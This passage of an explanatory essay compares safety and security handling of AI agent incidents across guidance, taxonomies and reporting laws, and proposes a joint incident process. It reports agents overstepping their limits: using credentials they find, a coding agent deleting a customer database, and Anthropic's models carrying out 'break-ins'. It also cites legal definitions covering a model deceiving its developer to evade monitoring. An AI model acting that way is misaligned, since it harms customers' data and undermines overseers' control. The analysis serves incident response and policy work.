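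Under the guidance, AI vendors should disclose vulnerabilities and any sign that their product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. For example, a vendor who learned that its agent tended to use credentials it happened to find should warn customers, even if nobody had exploited this. Operators should also prepare response plans for both attacks on an AI system and failures of the system itself. The guidance is voluntary, so a vendor has to make these disclosures only if a customer's contract requires them.

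The US standards body NIST opened an inquiry the following month with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST RFI*, the inquiry also covers harmful behaviour without malicious input, such as when a model satisfies the wording of its objective but defeats the purpose. The responses will inform future guidelines, including on limiting an agent's access.

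OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Many entries, such as hijacked goals and poisoned memory, involve an attacker. Others, including tool misuse and cascading failures, can also begin with an agent's own mistake. Developers can therefore use the list to check for accidents too, but it is unlikely to cover them as thoroughly as a hazard analysis would.

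Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of failures in AI agents distinguishes security failures from safety failures by outcome rather than intent. A security failure results in a loss of the agentic system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and often harms users or society. The taxonomy also separates failures that are new with agents from those already seen in other AI systems.

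The PocketOS deletion is awkward to classify this way because the agent kept working while a customer's database became unavailable. It was a security failure with no attacker if the "system" includes the database, but a safety failure if it includes only the agent. Two teams could follow the taxonomy and still classify the same event differently, so a company that uses it should first agree on what the system includes.

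### What companies have to report

Reporting laws matter more than taxonomies because they set deadlines. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to one of several listed harms (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025), so a malfunction can qualify even if no attacker caused it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software products, requires reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities and of severe incidents that affect a product's security. For an actively exploited vulnerability, NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* specifies reliable evidence that a malicious actor is exploiting the flaw. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* describes severe incidents as including harm to a product's ability to protect the availability or integrity of data, and its summary does not mention an attacker.

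| Law and trigger | Is an attacker necessary? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | No | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Cyber Resilience Act: actively exploited vulnerability | Yes | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | Apparently not | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 |
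| California's SB 53: critical safety incident | No | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act: critical safety incident | No | 72 hours |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, and the amendment did not postpone that article. But the duty probably doesn't apply to any systems yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

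If the PocketOS deletion happened in Europe today, probably none of these duties would clearly apply. A coding agent at a small software company is unlikely to be a high-risk system, nobody was hurt, and no malicious actor was involved. Only the severe-incident trigger is arguable, and it would require counting the coding tool as a product whose security was impaired, even though the tool did only what its permissions allowed.

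Data-protection law avoids this gap with a single duty that covers both accidents and attacks. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a breach of security that leads to accidental loss of personal data counts as a personal data breach, just as theft does. The company must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

### Preserving evidence and fixing the flaw

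The European rules also put competing pressures on companies after an incident. Under the AI Act, a provider must investigate and take corrective action, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a remedy is available, and other customers remain exposed until there is a remedy.

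These duties are compatible because the AI Act requires the provider to inform the authorities first, not to wait for their permission. In practice, however, a fix can destroy evidence. If a developer replaces an agent's model, investigators may never be able to reproduce what the old one did. Anthropic could rerun its four break-ins only because it had kept both the transcripts and the models.

Safety and security conflict more seriously over secrecy. Security teams often keep a flaw confidential until a patch is ready, because publishing it would help attackers. The Cyber Resilience Act lets national response teams delay sharing a report with each other on cybersecurity grounds. When a flaw can cause accidents but attackers can't exploit it, secrecy only keeps people from protecting themselves. If a flaw can both cause accidents and help attackers, a company can often publish the precaution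 without the details. Railway, for example, could have warned customers to keep a copy of their data elsewhere without explaining what a stolen token could do.

### Whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend on intent

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 is in force, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the start of the New York law. The texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a critical safety incident almost identically. It is any of four things:

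- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or copies them, without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

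None of the four requires a malicious person. SB 53's introductory findings mention "malicious uses and malfunctions", but New York's omit the phrase.

The definition of catastrophic risk still involves intent. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

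For a human, those crimes generally require a certain state of mind. If an agent working alone misreads an instruction and destroys $2 billion of a company's property, its conduct may not qualify as theft, because a person who did the same by mistake would not be a thief. The incident would then count only if the agent had evaded someone's control, and neither law defines evasion or loss of control. Some of the largest possible accidents could therefore fall outside both definitions because they involved no intent to harm.

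In practice, the severity requirements exclude far more cases than the intent requirements do. Anthropic's four break-ins injured nobody, caused known damage far below $1 billion and, according to Anthropic, involved no attempt to hide anything from the company. They would probably not have been reportable under either law, even if the models were large enough to be covered. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act with a broader test, which included events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, for example through autonomous behaviour or failed safeguards. The break-ins might have met that test. Dropping it spared developers some difficult judgements but also excluded near misses, which let safety engineers learn from failures with the least harm.

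The public will not see individual reports, because both laws exempt them from disclosure. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027 and New York from 2028. NHTSA's recall reports, by contrast, describe each defect and the events behind it. They let outsiders see that Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after a remedy, which totals alone would not have shown.

### The objection to national-security framing

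In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that national-security reasoning is weakening the safety thresholds that engineers have used for decades. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of quantitative risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy, technologists should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, about the risk people accept in everyday life.

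Starr worked during a nuclear arms race and had helped develop an atomic bomb, but he did not treat the race as a reason to drop the limits. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of now using a race to justify dropping limits. They argue that governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable, so technologists have set their own standards and justify them by citing competition with China and speculative existential risks. They call this "safety revisionism" because terms such as "safety case" keep their authority but lose their strict meaning.

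Khlaaf and Myers West argue that lower thresholds damage the security they are meant to protect, because unreliable AI in defence systems gives a rival more weaknesses to exploit. This is their reply to supporters of rapid adoption, who can argue that falling behind a rival is also dangerous. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a benchmark, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A model that makes half as many errors as human operators could still be more dangerous if all its copies make the same error at the same time.

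Their point about who sets the thresholds is well supported. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds. The claim that national-security framing itself lowers standards is less certain. The US National Security Agency and the FBI co-wrote the guidance that advises against letting language models make safety decisions, which is stricter than many companies would choose. But that guidance sets no numerical limit, so it does not replace the kind of threshold Starr had in mind.

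A major drawback of applying the old thresholds is that a strict regulator would have to keep large models out of the most critical systems for now, because nobody can yet show that such models meet them. Khlaaf and Myers West would accept that result, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify a weaker rule for decisions that can kill people.

### A joint process

A company can avoid most of these gaps by having a single process for incidents and using both kinds of analysis within it. CISA and ASD's ACSC come closest to recommending this, since they want operators to update both their incident response plans and their functional-safety procedures for attacks and failures alike. For a hosting company, the process might work like this:

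1. Anyone can report harm or a near miss to one address, without deciding whether it is a safety or a security matter.
2. Staff stop the harm and save the model version, instructions, logs and permissions before they change anything else.
3. A safety engineer estimates how often the event could recur with no attacker, and a security engineer works out what somebody could do with it deliberately.
4. One named person decides on the remedy, and both engineers check it.
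5. The company warns the people at risk, withholds details that would mainly help an attacker, and meets whichever legal deadline comes first.
6. Staff update the hazard log and the vulnerability record together.

The third step would have been the most useful at Railway. After the forum post of 13 April, a safety engineer could have counted how often customers reversed a deletion during the website's 48-hour delay, and used that to estimate how many were making the same mistake through the API, which had no delay. A security engineer would have noticed that a stolen token could do the same damage. Either finding would have justified adding the delay to the API, and both together would have made that change hard to postpone.

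The safety and security engineers both need to check the remedy because a change that solves one problem can create another. Locking an account after several suspicious commands stops a thief, but it may also stop an administrator who is trying to restore a database.

A joint process can be hard to run because safety and security engineers have different training, and a small company may have neither. One developer could still answer both questions on the same form in half an hour. One department's priorities may also take over, which Khlaaf and Myers West fear on a national scale. The company can limit this risk by keeping separate safety and security standards for closing an incident. Staff then couldn't dismiss a frequent accident because its severity score is low, or a flaw that any thief could use because it has caused few accidents.
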